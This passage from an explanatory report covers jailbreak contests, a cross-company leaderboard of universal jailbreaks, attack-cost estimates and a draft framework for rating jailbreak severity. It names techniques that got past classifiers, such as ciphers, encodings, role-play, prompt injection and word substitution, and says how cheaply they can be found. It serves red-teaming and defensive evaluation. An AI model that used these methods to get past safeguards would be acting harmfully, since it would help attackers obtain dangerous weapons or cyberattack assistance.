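| | 2024 bounty | 2025 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active (estimated) | 339 |
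| Hours (estimated) | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Mostly one retry after grading | An automated grader throughout |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |

Anthropic called one of the four jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer and substantially change the prompt for some other questions. The other two got answers to every question but relied on techniques that didn't meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

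The most successful methods included ciphers and encodings, role-play, prompt injection, and replacing forbidden words with harmless ones. The kinds of obfuscation described in earlier sections therefore still worked on a system trained against them.

The demonstration doesn't show that the newer system was weaker. The difference between no successes in 4,720 hours and one success in 3,700 hours could easily be chance, and the conditions differed. Participants in the demonstration could check each answer with the grader, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live service, it could have investigated the accounts that set off the most blocks and retrained the classifiers.

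On the other hand, Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so the results from the first five days partly reflect unpaid effort. All four successes came at the very end, which suggests that a longer contest would have produced more.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Both contests tested one company's safeguards, but in July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of four companies' models based on known techniques. Timm and colleagues broke jailbreaks down into 67 components. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 change the form of the text (for example by encoding it), and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

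They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests per subject first. If at least half succeeded, they tried it on 24 others, and if at least half of those succeeded, on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one subject.

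| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert found few new weak points. On the two vulnerable models, the expert's attacks and the random ones did best in nearly the same subjects.

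The test covers each company's whole set of safeguards, so it can't show how much an input classifier contributed. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's classifiers. They recommend input filters as one of several layers because obfuscation can often get past a filter that reads only text.

They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They cite Zhu and colleagues for the claim that jailbreaks no longer reduce the quality of answers from capable models, but that study found that complex ciphers still caused large losses in quality.

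### Why the search gives a floor

A search for jailbreaks can only establish a minimum for how many exist. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, about 300,000 could work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol even though the test found none.

The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a set of 600 human-labelled answers, and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. If these error rates held for every request, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to reach the 75% mark.

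Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target, because adaptive searches are expensive to run on many models and requests. They acknowledge that such searches can be especially effective against the best-defended systems. Days after the leaderboard came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a perfect result, to help with cyberattacks.

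### Cost of attack as a measure

*On average*, a random search costs:

Cost of finding a jailbreak = cost of testing one combination ÷ share of combinations that work

About one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. Together with the published prices, these rates imply that testing a combination cost roughly $4 on Grok and $5 on Gemini. These estimates ignore Timm and colleagues' correction for jailbreaks that closely resemble each other.

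The cost of finding a jailbreak is a more informative measure than whether one exists, because every system probably has one. It also allows comparisons between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, notes that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor. But the cost depends on the attacker's method. An attacker with FAR.AI's tools need not pay more than $58 to jailbreak Grok. For Claude Fable 5, $14,000 is a minimum only for an attacker who uses the same random search, and a better method could cost far less. AISI's adaptive search, for example, used only about $330 worth of queries, though it attacked a different system and AISI's accounts could not be banned.

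The estimate also leaves out the skilled work of building the tools and the risk of losing accounts. Only the first attacker pays for the search, however. If someone spends $14,000 on a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it before the developer patches it, the search cost $14 per user. A fast patch therefore makes attacks more expensive per user, even if the next jailbreak is no harder to find.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

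A developer that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which to deal with first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyberattacks. It resembles CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
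|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large sums, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

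Capability gain and scope measure severity, while deployment and discovery measure likelihood. Together the four scores give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other three can change it. Suppose a prompt that anyone can find online scores 3 for scope, deployment and discovery, but 0 for gain because free tools already provide the same output. An unpublished technique scores 3 for gain, 2 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery. The online prompt has the higher total, 9 against 6, but the developer should patch the unpublished technique first.

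Tom's Hardware finds the draft strikingly similar to one that Anthropic published in July 2026. There, a jailbreak with no capability gain is "informational" and needs no further scoring. Reviewers can raise the final rating, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe then if it made a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero now, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

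Severity ratings matter for classifiers because every patch can block more harmless requests. A developer could leave a minor bypass open if closing it would disrupt many programmers' work. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass is right, the bypass would have scored at or near zero for capability gain. An agreed rating might have made a slower or narrower fix easier to defend.

Because the baseline is what attackers can already do, a jailbreak of a better-protected model gets a lower score when another company's model is easy to jailbreak. That is a fair description of the added risk, but it means the weakest safeguards on the market can make repairs elsewhere less urgent. The score for discovery can also jump from 0 to 3 on the day someone posts the technique, so developers would have to rate old reports again.

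The four scores don't count how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scheme, treats this count as a central part of severity. The count would also help decide which reports developers should share with each other. A common scale doesn't solve the problem that Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise about developers grading reports on their own products, because a company could still understate the scores. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

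### Whether defenders are gaining

Anthropic argues that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks take a lot of effort to produce, and several results fit this. In FAR.AI's test, known techniques that work well on some models failed completely on others, including the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's 2026 bounty tests, participants found only one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. An imperfect classifier can be enough if finding a jailbreak takes so long that most attackers give up or get caught.

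The opposing view is that attackers keep breaking the defenses. The 2025 demonstration was broken within a week, experts later broke a system that had held against bounty participants, and the mathematical results on filters give no reason to expect a final fix. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found in December 2026 that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Attackers can also switch to whichever model is easiest to break, in which case one company's progress protects the public less than its test results suggest.

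The two views are partly about different attackers. Good evidence shows that the best-defended models have become much harder targets for people who copy techniques from the internet. No comparable series of tests over time exists for skilled teams using adaptive search, so it is plausible but unproven that their attacks now take more effort. Gray Swan's new prompt-injection figures do not settle this either. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, but the test allowed just 15 attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' search often needed more than that even against weak detectors.

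Automation could help either attackers or developers. Attackers can search for jailbreaks with less effort, but a developer can run the same searches first and train on the results. Timm and colleagues point out that jailbreaks a program can find with few resources are also easy to patch, and they suggest using their method to generate training data. The developer has the advantage of searching without being blocked or banned, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak that the developer missed.
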